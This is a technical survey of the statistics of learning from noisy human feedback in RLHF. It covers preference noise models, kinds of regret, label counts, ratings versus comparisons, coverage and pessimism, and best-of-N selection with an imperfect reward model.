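# Sample complexity and regret when AI systems are aligned from noisy human feedback

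## Rewards, noisy judgments and regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) steers a language model towards the answers people want without anyone writing down what makes an answer good. People compare or score sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The judgments are noisy, because two people often disagree about the same pair of answers and one person may choose differently on another day. They also cost money to collect. Noise and cost together limit how good the trained model can become, and researchers in statistics and learning theory try to work out that limit. They usually measure regret, the amount by which the trained model falls short of the best one available.

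### From labels to a policy

A prompt x is what the user writes, and a response y is what the model writes back. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses for each prompt, so a language model is a policy. Each response has a true reward r(x, y), a number that measures how good it is as an answer to x. Nobody observes this number, so people supply labels, each a single judgment, and engineers fit a reward model to those labels to estimate the true reward.

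Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the usual training sequence with the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. Developers first train a language model on text. They then sample prompts, have existing models write several responses to each, ask a person to rank the responses, and fit a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they fine-tune the language model to score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before this preference training.

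The existence of a single true reward is a substantial assumption. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this assumption makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noise around a common truth, when some conflicts are differences in values. Most of the theory accepts the assumption because it lets one calculate the effect of noise. Averaging does not remove errors that annotators share, so those errors need separate treatment.

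### Ratings and comparisons

Suppose a person gives a response a numerical score. The simplest model of that rating is

rating = r(x, y) + ε,

where the noise ε averages zero and has standard deviation σ. If the true reward is 3.4 and σ is 1, then with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise about two thirds of ratings fall between 2.4 and 4.4. Actual scores from one to five fit this only roughly, since they are whole numbers and cannot leave the scale.

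In a comparison the person sees two responses and picks one. Write g for the gap in true reward between the first and the second. The person prefers the first response when g + ε is positive, so the label records only the sign of a noisy gap. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the probability that the first response wins is the probability that ε is smaller than g. That probability is the cumulative distribution function of the noise, evaluated at g, and each choice of noise therefore gives its own preference model:

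- Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives the Thurstone model, in which the first response wins with probability Φ(g/σ), Φ being the standard normal distribution function.
- Logistic noise, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, gives the Bradley-Terry model, in which the first response wins with probability s(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat both as members of one family, along with the Gaussian model of ratings. The same formulas also follow if each response gets its own noisy score and the higher score wins. If the two noise terms follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference is logistic and the result is Bradley-Terry, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also shows. If they are Gaussian, as in the rating model, the result is Thurstone with noise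 of √2·σ, because the difference includes the errors of both ratings. If σ and the true gap are both 1, the better response gets the higher rating about 76% of the time.

The table gives the chance that one comparison picks the better response. The Thurstone column uses Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the logistic noise, about 1.81. The last column gives the average true reward lost by trusting a single comparison, calculated as the gap times the chance of a wrong Bradley-Terry label.

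| Gap in true reward | Correct, Bradley-Terry | Correct, Thurstone | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 54% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 86% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 0.07 |

The choice between the two models matters little at these gaps. The last column shows that expected regret is highest at intermediate gaps. Mistakes are most frequent when the responses are nearly equal, but each one then causes little regret, and mistakes are rare when the gap is large.

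These percentages assume an inverse temperature b of 1. In general the Bradley-Terry probability is s(b·g), where a high b means little noise. At b = 5 a gap of 0.2 is as easy to judge as a gap of 1 is at b = 1. At b = 0 every label is a coin toss. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 simulated Bradley-Terry labels, of which 33.6% differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen. A fixed gap of about 0.68 on every pair would produce the same error rate. Bradley-Terry errors become rarer as the gap grows, whereas random reversals made after the preference has formed are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones.

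RLHF relies mostly on comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reason: annotators find it easier to compare answers than to give one an absolute score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes interfaces that also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, on five- or eight-point scales, some of which allow ties. The developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a simple choice between responses before training the reward model.

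Fitting the reward model then means choosing the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each label adds −log s(score of winner − score of loser) to a total that training minimises. A label adds about 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser, but about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points lower, so confident mistakes have a large effect on the fit.

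No number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards. Two responses worth 1 and 2 produce the same choice probabilities as two worth 101 and 102, and the unknown constant added to the rewards can differ for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this for Bradley-Terry and concludes that a reward model's raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. Theorists usually fix the constant by convention; both Shah and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues require a set of parameters to sum to zero. The constant doesn't affect which response to a given prompt is best, but it matters for setting a minimum acceptable score, because comparisons can't show whether the better of two responses is any good.

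The unit of reward is also arbitrary. Doubling every reward and halving b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, a point that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) make in terms of temperature in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A statement about regret therefore means little until someone has fixed the scale of the rewards, usually by assuming they lie between 0 and 1. Noise is useful here because a judge who errs more often on close pairs reveals how close the responses are, whereas a perfectly consistent judge reveals only which one is better.

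### Three kinds of regret

*Simple regret* applies to the policy that comes out at the end. For each prompt, take the true reward of the best response and subtract the expected true reward of what the policy produces; then average over prompts in proportion to how often they occur:

simple regret = average over x of [ max over y of r(x, y) − expected r(x, y) under the policy ].

Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026) use this definition in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, and Zhu and colleagues call the same quantity suboptimality. Regret suits comparison data well partly because the unknown constant for each prompt cancels in the subtraction.

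*Cumulative regret* adds up the same loss over T rounds of learning, using the policy as it stood in each round. Suppose 90% of an assistant's prompts are about cooking and 10% are about tax. After training, it gives the best response on cooking and a response 0.5 worse than the best on tax, so its simple regret is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it learned over 1,000 rounds and lost an average of 0.4 per round in the first 200 and 0.05 in the other 800, its cumulative regret is 80 + 40 = 120. A second assistant that experimented freely throughout might lose 0.4 in every round, for a cumulative regret of 400, but end with a simple regret of only 0.01.

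Which assistant did better depends on who received the responses along the way. If paid annotators read them, a bad response harmed nobody and only the final policy counts. Brunskill and colleagues compare this to a monitored clinical trial, where doctors accept some risk for a limited time to find a good treatment sooner. But if the labels come from customers using the product, every poor response is a real loss. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that, for a learner choosing repeatedly among a few options, the smaller the cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret must be. The learner has to keep trying every option in a fixed share of rounds to reduce simple regret as fast as possible in the long run, but it must try the inferior ones only about log T times to keep cumulative regret low.

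*KL-regularised regret* redefines a policy's value as its expected true reward minus (1/η) times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. The divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference policy's, and a large η means a weak penalty. The regret is the shortfall from the highest value any policy can reach. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(η·r(x, y)), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

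This measure can rank policies quite differently from simple regret. One example has a single prompt, two responses with rewards 1 and 0, a reference policy that picks each response with probability 1/2, and η = 1.

| Policy | Picks the better response | Simple regret | KL-regularised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Best under the penalty | 73% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Always the better response | 100% | 0 | 0.31 |

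A policy that never errs has the worst KL-regularised regret of the three, and a policy with none at all still gives the worse answer 27% of the time. At η = 5 the policy that is best under the penalty picks the better response more than 99% of the time, and the disagreement mostly disappears. A bound on one kind of regret should not be read as a bound on another without checking η. (Knox and colleagues use "regret" in yet another sense, for a quantity that people may have in mind when they judge a sequence of actions.)

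### How many labels, and how many a budget buys

Sample complexity is the number of labels n that a method needs to bring its regret below a target ε. Because the labels are random, the guarantee usually allows a small probability of failure δ, so with at least n labels the regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee normally has to hold for every possible true reward function in some class, such as those linear in a known list of features. Sample complexity is therefore a worst case over what people might want, and it grows with the richness of the class and with the noise.

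A budget of B at a price of c per label buys n = B/c labels, which limits how low a regret one can promise. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks. At an assumed price of $10 per comparison, that would buy 50,000 labels. Fewer would be usable, because buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches for poor quality. If they discard a fifth of all the labels, n falls to 40,000 and the effective price rises to $12.50 per label.

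Labels from AI models are far cheaper, and many projects now use them, though Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The book's page on the website of its publisher, Manning, gives a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. A lower c therefore buys more labels, but of a different kind, so n alone does not determine which labels are the better purchase.

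### What an average leaves out

All three kinds of regret average over prompts, so regret can be low even when a system makes a rare and severe error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a simple regret of 0.01 could mean a loss of 0.01 on every prompt, or the best response on 99 prompts in 100 and the worst possible response on the other. The 0-to-1 scale also caps the loss from any single response at 1, so a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 prompts adds at most 0.0001 to the regret, however bad it is.

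In its *Learning Theory* agenda, a list of research problems, the UK AI Security Institute says that online training, which keeps collecting feedback as the model changes, can reduce the mismatch between training and use. But it provides only an average-case regret bound, so single errors could still occur. The institute wants methods for high-stakes settings in which one error could cause large-scale harm. A regret bound also covers only the mix of prompts over which it averages, and users or attackers may submit a different mix.

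Theorists deliberately chose simple regret, the more lenient criterion. Brunskill and colleagues note that requiring the learner to find the best action in every context might take many more samples, with much of the effort going into situations that rarely arise. That effort would be wasted for a joke recommender, one of their test cases, but an assistant that can recommend a drug dose may most need labels in those rare situations.

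## How many noisy labels it takes to learn a reward

### Two responses

Suppose a prompt has two candidate responses, and the true reward of the first is higher by Δ. A developer asks n people which is better and keeps the one with more votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1, each person picks the better response with probability s(Δ), so its expected share of the votes is also s(Δ). When Δ is small, this is about 1/2 + Δ/4, because the slope of s at zero is 1/4. The vote fails to pick the better response if that response's actual share is 1/2 or less.

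Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that can happen. With n independent yes-or-no answers, the observed share falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Putting t = Δ/4 gives

probability of keeping the worse response ≤ e^(−nΔ²/8),

which is no more than δ once

n ≥ 8 log(1/δ)/Δ²,

with log the natural logarithm. For Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 96, and using the exact s(0.5) = 0.62 instead of the approximation gives 100. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, since it covers every possible set of odds. For these particular odds about 45 comparisons would do.

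A gap of 0.05 takes 100 times as many comparisons as a gap of 0.5, whereas going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many. At other noise levels, bΔ replaces the gap Δ, so halving b quadruples the number of comparisons.

Ratings lead to a similar formula. Let each response receive m ratings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The difference between the two average scores is centred on Δ and has variance 2σ²/m, so it comes out negative with probability at most e^(−mΔ²/(4σ²)). The developer therefore needs

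m ≥ 4σ² log(1/δ)/Δ²

ratings per response. At σ = 1, with Δ and δ as before, that is 48 for each response and 96 in total, against 100 comparisons. The less cautious calculation gives 44 ratings against 45 comparisons, so the near-tie isn't an accident of the inequality.

Both calculations assume a particular shape for the noise and only two possible answers per prompt, though real prompts have more. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. It calculates how many noisy human rankings are needed to order a set of items, allowing mistakes only between items whose rewards differ by less than a chosen tolerance. The method requires an upper limit on the variance of the noise but not the noise's exact shape, and the number of rankings it uses matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors.

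### When comparing beats scoring

When σ changes, ratings and comparisons no longer require similar numbers of labels. The developer needs 384 ratings if σ = 2 and only 24 if σ = 0.5, while the number of comparisons stays at 100. In general, ratings require fewer labels than comparisons when σ is below 1/b.

There is an old argument that ratings should always be the better choice. Anyone who has two ratings can see which is higher, so a pair of ratings contains everything a comparison does, plus the size of the difference. Suppose a person really does compare two responses by privately scoring each, with σ = 1, and reporting the higher. Then the example takes about 78 comparisons but only 48 pairs of ratings. Discarding the sizes raises the number of pairs by a little more than half. (Even so, 48 pairs are 96 ratings, so comparisons still win if every label costs the same.)

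But people don't seem to compare that way. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each task to 100 workers and assigned each worker at random to a scoring version or a comparing version. They then turned the scores into comparisons and counted errors:

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
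|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Originality and clarity of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks, though the advantage was small for taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot's answers. Taglines have no correct score, so their error was measured by how often workers disagreed. Comparing also required only one answer per pair instead of two, which may partly explain why it took less time.

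Comparisons have a lower error rate, but each one carries less information than a good score. To test which method works better overall, Shah, Parekh and colleagues fitted a model to the answers of five workers at a time, for the three tasks with suitable data. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three. They also recovered the actual values much better for distances (a squared error of 0.17 against 0.33) and somewhat better for piano notes, but the two methods did equally well for spelling mistakes.

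The accompanying theory covers d items with n labels spread evenly over them. With ratings, the smallest worst-case squared error per item is dσ²/n. With Thurstone comparisons, where σ is the noise in a comparison, it is proportional to dσ²/n times a factor that depends on the range of rewards relative to that noise. Since n and d enter both formulas in the same way, a larger budget never changes which method is better. The theory is much less precise about where one method becomes better than the other, because the upper and lower bounds on that factor are at least 400,000 times apart. In the later *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and colleagues still leave the exact boundary to future work. The practical advice from 2014, which is to try both methods on a few questions with known answers and measure the noise, is sounder.

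Actual rating scales are also coarse. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) prove in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* that a fine-grained ranking takes many more ratings than comparisons, even when nobody makes mistakes. If a person always gives three stars to everything between 2.5 and 3.5, repeating the question never separates a 3.1 from a 3.4. Noise can help, because with σ = 1 on a whole-number scale, the 3.4 gets four stars more often than the 3.1. Rounding then adds only about 8% to the variance of a rating, except near the ends of the scale.

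AI judges may have the opposite problem of being too consistent. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a study of learning from comparisons, used two versions of Google's Gemini to judge text descriptions of a simulated lunar lander's flight. It reports that both versions did better at comparing than at scoring, and that the stronger version ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately. The stronger version gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a nine and 274 a zero, and half the pairs it scored were ties. Its direct rankings almost never tied.

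Developers can also collect both ratings and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 items and made each comparison cost as much as eight ratings. They spent part of the budget on ratings, then used the rest to compare items that looked good so far. They measured accuracy with a correlation that gives more weight to the best items. At the largest budget they tried, it rose from about 0.6 with either kind of label alone to over 0.9 with both. The split hardly mattered as long as each kind received at least 10% of the budget. Mixing brought no gain in a simpler simulation where both kinds cost the same, pairs were chosen at random and every item counted equally. The emphasis on top items suits RLHF, which trains for high scores. However, the simulated rewards had unusually large gaps at the top, which makes the case for mixing look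 stronger.

Once ratings have been collected, one can fit the reward model to the ratings themselves or to differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and finds that, for rewards that are linear in known features, neither is always better. Suppose annotators mark down every answer about tax because the subject bores them. This effect is the same for all answers to a prompt, so taking differences removes it, whereas it may distort the estimates of a model fitted to the raw ratings. But if the responses to each prompt are much alike, the differences contain little information and the estimates become less stable.

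### Learning many parameters at once

No developer can hold a separate vote on every pair of responses to every prompt, so a reward model has to generalise. The simplest one that does is linear. It describes each response by d features and treats the true reward as a weighted sum of them. If θ is the list of d weights and v is the difference between the two responses' features, then the gap in true reward is θ·v, the sum of each feature difference times its weight. The first response wins with probability s(b·θ·v). This model is logistic regression. Each comparison provides some information about every weight whose feature differs between the two responses, and no pair has to appear twice.

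Hsu and Mazumdar (2024), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, work out how many labels this takes when the entries of v are independent standard normal numbers. They fix the length of θ at 1, so that b alone sets the noise, and ask for an estimate within distance ε of the true θ. (From here on ε is an error in the parameters, not a noise term.) Up to constants and logarithms, the number of labels is

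- d/(b²ε²) for high noise, when b is below about 1;
- d/(bε²) for moderate noise, when b is between about 1 and 1/ε;
- d/ε for low noise, when b is above about 1/ε.

Take d = 100 and ε = 0.1. An estimate that accurate puts about 3% of random pairs in the wrong order.

| b | Labels that a noiseless judge would reverse | Formula | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | d/(b²ε²) | 40,000 |
| 1 | 33% | d/(b²ε²) or d/(bε²) | 10,000 |
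| 5 | 11% | d/(bε²) | 2,000 |
| 10 | 5% | d/(bε²) or d/ε | 1,000 |

Raising b from 0.5 to 1 cuts the number of labels needed by three quarters. Raising b from 5 to 10 halves the number, and raising b from 10 to 100 doesn't reduce it further.

These figures are good for comparing noise levels but not for deciding how many labels to collect. At b = 1, a standard large-sample calculation that keeps the constants gives about 48,000 labels instead of 10,000. Hsu and Mazumdar's lower bound for the same case shows only that fewer than about 210 labels are not enough. The count is also proportional to d, the number of features. Zhu and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed, which can easily give thousands. With 4,000 features and the same assumptions about how they vary, every figure in the table would be 40 times larger.

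The regimes differ because b determines which comparisons are informative. A label is informative about θ if a small change in θ would noticeably change the odds of that label. When b is small, the odds are close to even for nearly every pair, and s has a slope of about 1/4 throughout. Every pair then provides a little information, in proportion to b². The number of labels needed therefore scales as d/(b²ε²), with the same dependence on noise as in the vote between two responses.

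When b is large, most pairs have an obvious winner, and adjusting θ slightly leaves it just as obvious. Only pairs with a gap smaller than about 1/b remain in doubt, and they make up roughly 1/b of the total. Each of these still contributes information in proportion to b², so the average information per pair grows in proportion to b, and the number of labels needed scales as d/(bε²). Less noise still helps in this regime, but the number of labels falls as 1/b rather than 1/b² because fewer pairs are informative.

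When noise is very low, learning is limited by how few pairs can reveal an error in the estimate. An estimate with error ε ranks pairs differently from the true θ only when their gaps are of order ε or less, and such pairs make up about ε/π of the total. A developer has to look at some multiple of 1/ε pairs to find one of them, and about d times as many to estimate d weights. At this noise level the labels on such pairs are already mostly correct, so reducing the noise further makes no difference.

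The third regime applies only when the target is modest. If b = 10 and the developer wants ε = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the threshold 1/ε rises to 100. The noise then counts as moderate, and the requirement is 100,000 labels, not 10,000. For any fixed amount of noise, the number of labels eventually grows as 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

Reaching these numbers requires a suitable fitting method. At high noise, it is enough to point each difference vector towards the winner, add the vectors and keep the direction of the sum. That method needs about d/ε² labels however large b is, so at b = 10 it would use 10,000 labels where 1,000 suffice. For low noise, Hsu and Mazumdar look for the weights that put the fewest training pairs in the wrong order, but finding those weights is computationally hard in general. They didn't know of a practical algorithm for the cases in between. *Learning sparse generalized linear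 models with binary outcomes via iterative hard thresholding* (2025) gives one that is optimal at every noise level, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why clearer answers can make a bound worse

Many theorems about preference learning appear to contradict all this, because their error bounds grow as the gaps between responses grow and the labels become less noisy. For example, the parameter bound of Zhu and colleagues, which matters in the next section, divides by the slope of s at the largest gap the analysis allows, so the number of labels it requires is proportional to one over the slope squared. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0, about 0.105 at a gap of 2 and about 0.0025 at a gap of 6. Raising the largest gap from 0 to 6 therefore multiplies the required labels by about 10,000. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues,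 2025) improves other parts of this bound, particularly for non-linear rewards, but still divides by the smallest slope. Since lowering the noise has the same effect as widening every gap, a company that hired more careful annotators would seem to need more labels.

Part of the explanation is that these theorems are about estimating how much better one response is than another, which is harder than finding the better one. The table shows both tasks for a single pair of responses, at b = 1. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap (its typical error) to 0.5.

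| Gap | Slope of s | One comparison picks the better response | Comparisons to measure the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | no better response exists | 16 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 88% | 38 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 99.8% | about 1,600 |

At a gap of 6, one comparison nearly always identifies the better response. Distinguishing a gap of 6 from a gap of 7 takes many more comparisons, because it depends on how often the worse response wins, and at a gap of 6 that happens only about once in 400 comparisons. If a developer collects 100 comparisons, there is a 78% chance that the better response wins all of them, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite.

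The same split between order and size appears with d parameters. In *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) describe how a stronger signal makes the direction of the parameter vector (the relative weights of the features) easier to learn but its length harder to learn. Hsu and Mazumdar avoid the second problem by fixing the length at 1. If the length is also unknown, the full vector to estimate is b·θ, and *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (2026) gives the best achievable error as of order √(bd/n) + √(b³/n). With d = 100, n = 10,000 and constants ignored, increasing b from 1 to 10 reduces the error in direction from 0.1 to about 0.03 but raises the error in the full vector from about 0.11 to about 0.63.

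A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response depends only on the direction, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which response is best. A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the length. If the reward model doubles every gap between rewards, training behaves as if η were twice as large, and the policy moves further from the reference policy than the developer intended.

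But the exponential penalty is too pessimistic for many datasets, even when the length matters, because a theorem that uses only the smallest slope treats every pair as if it had the largest gap. In the random design of Hsu and Mazumdar, the difference vectors point in all directions, so some pairs always have a small gap. At b = 10, about 8% of pairs still have odds of 73 to 27 or closer. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design*, show that the average slope under this design falls only in proportion to 1/b, whereas the slope at a fixed gap falls exponentially. The close pairs provide most of the information, and there are enough of them to keep the number of labels needed polynomial in b.

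The problem does arise when there are no close pairs. Chardon and colleagues note that some exponential dependence on the length is unavoidable if one assumes only that the features rarely take extreme values. If paired responses differ only in whether they contain a dangerous factual error, and such an error lowers the reward by 6 points, then every informative pair has a gap of 6, and averaging cannot create a closer one. Alovisetti and colleagues meet a related difficulty when people report only their favourite from a set of items instead of ranking them all. The number of labels needed then depends on how often the least popular item wins, because an item that almost never comes first leaves almost no evidence of how it ranks against the other losing items.

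If a developer samples both responses from the same model, many pairs will probably be close in reward. Pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's produces easy, consistent labels, which look like high-quality data but reveal less about the size of the rewards. A mix of small and large reward gaps is safer. Before paying for all the labels, the developer can check for this mix by having several people judge a sample of pairs and looking for pairs they disagree on.

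Another way around the problem is to ask people for something other than a choice, such as a rating. At σ = 1, measuring a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 ratings, eight per response, whether the gap is 0 or 6, provided the scale is wide enough. This is the clearest case for ratings over comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay for one response over another, instead of asking for a score.

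Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the time people take to choose, which an interface can record without extra work. In their model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, so easy choices are quick. As the gap in reward between two responses grows from 4 to 6, the chance of picking the better one rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the average decision time drops by almost a third. When they use the times as well as the choices, the error grows polynomially with the size of the rewards instead of exponentially. Their tests used synthetic data and preferences between images. With text, people may answer slowly just because a response is long, so the method would have to separate reading time from deciding time.

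## From an estimated reward to a policy

The simplest way to turn an estimated reward into a policy is to always give the response with the highest estimate, which is called the greedy policy. If no estimate is wrong by more than e, this policy's regret is at most 2e, because the estimate can be at most e too low for the best response and at most e too high for the chosen one.

A fixed set of labels rarely supports such a guarantee. It keeps the reward model's error small on average over the pairs that people compared, but the greedy policy chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. With thousands of possible responses, that response is often one whose reward the model overestimates.

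### The directions that comparisons cover

Zhu and colleagues make this precise for linear rewards. A reward model with estimated weights θ̂ predicts a gap of θ̂·v for a pair whose true gap is θ·v. Square the difference between the two, average over the n labelled pairs and take the square root. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is at most

K · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where K is a constant that includes the slope penalty from the previous section.

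This bound applies only to the error over labelled pairs. Suppose the two answers in each comparison differ in only one feature, and in 1% of comparisons that feature is whether the answer cites a source. The weight on citations can then be wrong by ten times the bound, because its squared error counts in only one pair out of 100. If no comparison varies citations, the labels don't limit that error.

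Zhu and colleagues use this weakness to build a counterexample. One prompt has four responses, which differ in two relevant features. For illustration, the first feature could be an invented source, which lowers the true reward by 1, and the second a worked example, which raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Invented source | Worked example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1 |
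| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. Nobody judges D, the best response, but its reward can still be estimated well because it depends only on the weight given to a worked example, which the many comparisons of A with B determine well.

The weight of an invented source is estimated from a single label, the comparison of B with C. B wins that comparison with probability s(−1), about 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the invented source a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks A or B and loses at least 1. Raising n only adds comparisons of A with B, so the 27% never falls. The expected regret stays near 0.27 for large n, and by the theorem it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The average error over labelled pairs still shrinks towards zero, as the bound implies.

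This dataset would be easy to fix, since comparing B with C eleven times instead of once would cut the chance of the mistake to about 5%. But a developer who receives a finished dataset needs a method that works despite such gaps.

### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism as the remedy. Their method keeps every set of weights within the error bound of θ̂, scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of those weights gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward. The penalty is large for policies that favour responses the comparisons cover badly. In the example, A and B get a large penalty because their comparison with the rest depends on one label. D gets a small one, so the method chooses D when n is large. At smaller n it may choose C, which lowers the reward by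 only 0.1.

The proof takes three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ the true weights are among those kept, so the chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic score.
2. That score is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic score, since the method picked the highest.
3. The regret is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's true value and its own pessimistic score.

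Only uncertainty about the best policy appears in the last step. The resulting bound is

regret ≤ K · Λ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

up to a constant factor, where Λ measures how badly the comparisons cover the average features of the best policy's responses. The greedy policy needs good coverage of the best policy and also of whatever it might wrongly prefer, which can be anything.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of Λ√(d/n) in the worst case. The number of labels needed to reach a regret of ε therefore grows as Λ²d/ε², so coverage three times as bad requires nine times as many labels. If the data don't cover the best policy, the same bound holds with any other policy in its place, so the method's regret is still bounded relative to the best policy that the data do cover.

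Coverage has to be measured relative to a baseline, because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so coverage measured from zero is infinitely bad, even though that feature doesn't affect which response is better. Subtracting (1, 0) from both feature vectors removes the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

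For a neural network, nobody can list all the plausible reward models, so developers have to approximate. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy as one approximation, since it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses that standard procedure for linear rewards. The procedure's simple regret is of order √(d/n) times a coverage factor, plus up to 1/η times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy.

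Both parts of this bound are less reassuring than the pessimistic bound. The coverage factor depends on the worst-covered direction, not just on how well the data cover the best policy. In the four-response example, it grows like √n and cancels the benefit of extra labels. The second part doesn't shrink with n either, unless the developer weakens the penalty. If the reference policy gives the best response once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9, so η = 100 leaves a gap of up to 0.07. The penalty is a sensible precaution, but this bound doesn't show that it can substitute for pessimism.

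Nika and colleagues also study direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. Leaving out coverage, the error from the labels is then of order η·d′/n, where d′ is the number of features in the policy. When η is chosen to balance this error against the penalty gap, the total is of order √(d′/n), which shrinks more slowly as n grows. A later section covers cases where the faster rate holds. In these bounds, which method needs fewer labels depends largely on whether the reward or the policy takes more features to describe.

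### Picking the best of N responses

A developer can also use a reward model without further training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

The effect of errors is easy to calculate when the true rewards and the errors are both Gaussian. Let the true rewards of sampled responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward model's score be the true reward plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The error is fixed for each response, so rescoring a response doesn't average it away.

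A perfect scorer choosing among N responses obtains an expected true reward of M, the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives this result and notes that M approaches √(2 log N) from below. For N = 100, M is 2.51. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Half the variance of the scores comes from the true reward, so on average half of any score is true reward. The chosen response has an expected true reward of about 1.77, and the reward model overrates it by about 1.77 on average. A perfect scorer would reach the same expected true reward with about 16 responses.

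In general the expected true reward is M/√(1 + σ²):

| Standard deviation of the error | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect scorer) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 2.24 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.45 |

With σ = 2, choosing from a thousand samples gives a worse answer than choosing from ten with a perfect scorer. The shortfall from a perfect scorer also grows with N, from 0.45 to 0.95 when σ = 1. Still, the values in every row rise with N, so a larger N never makes the answer worse.

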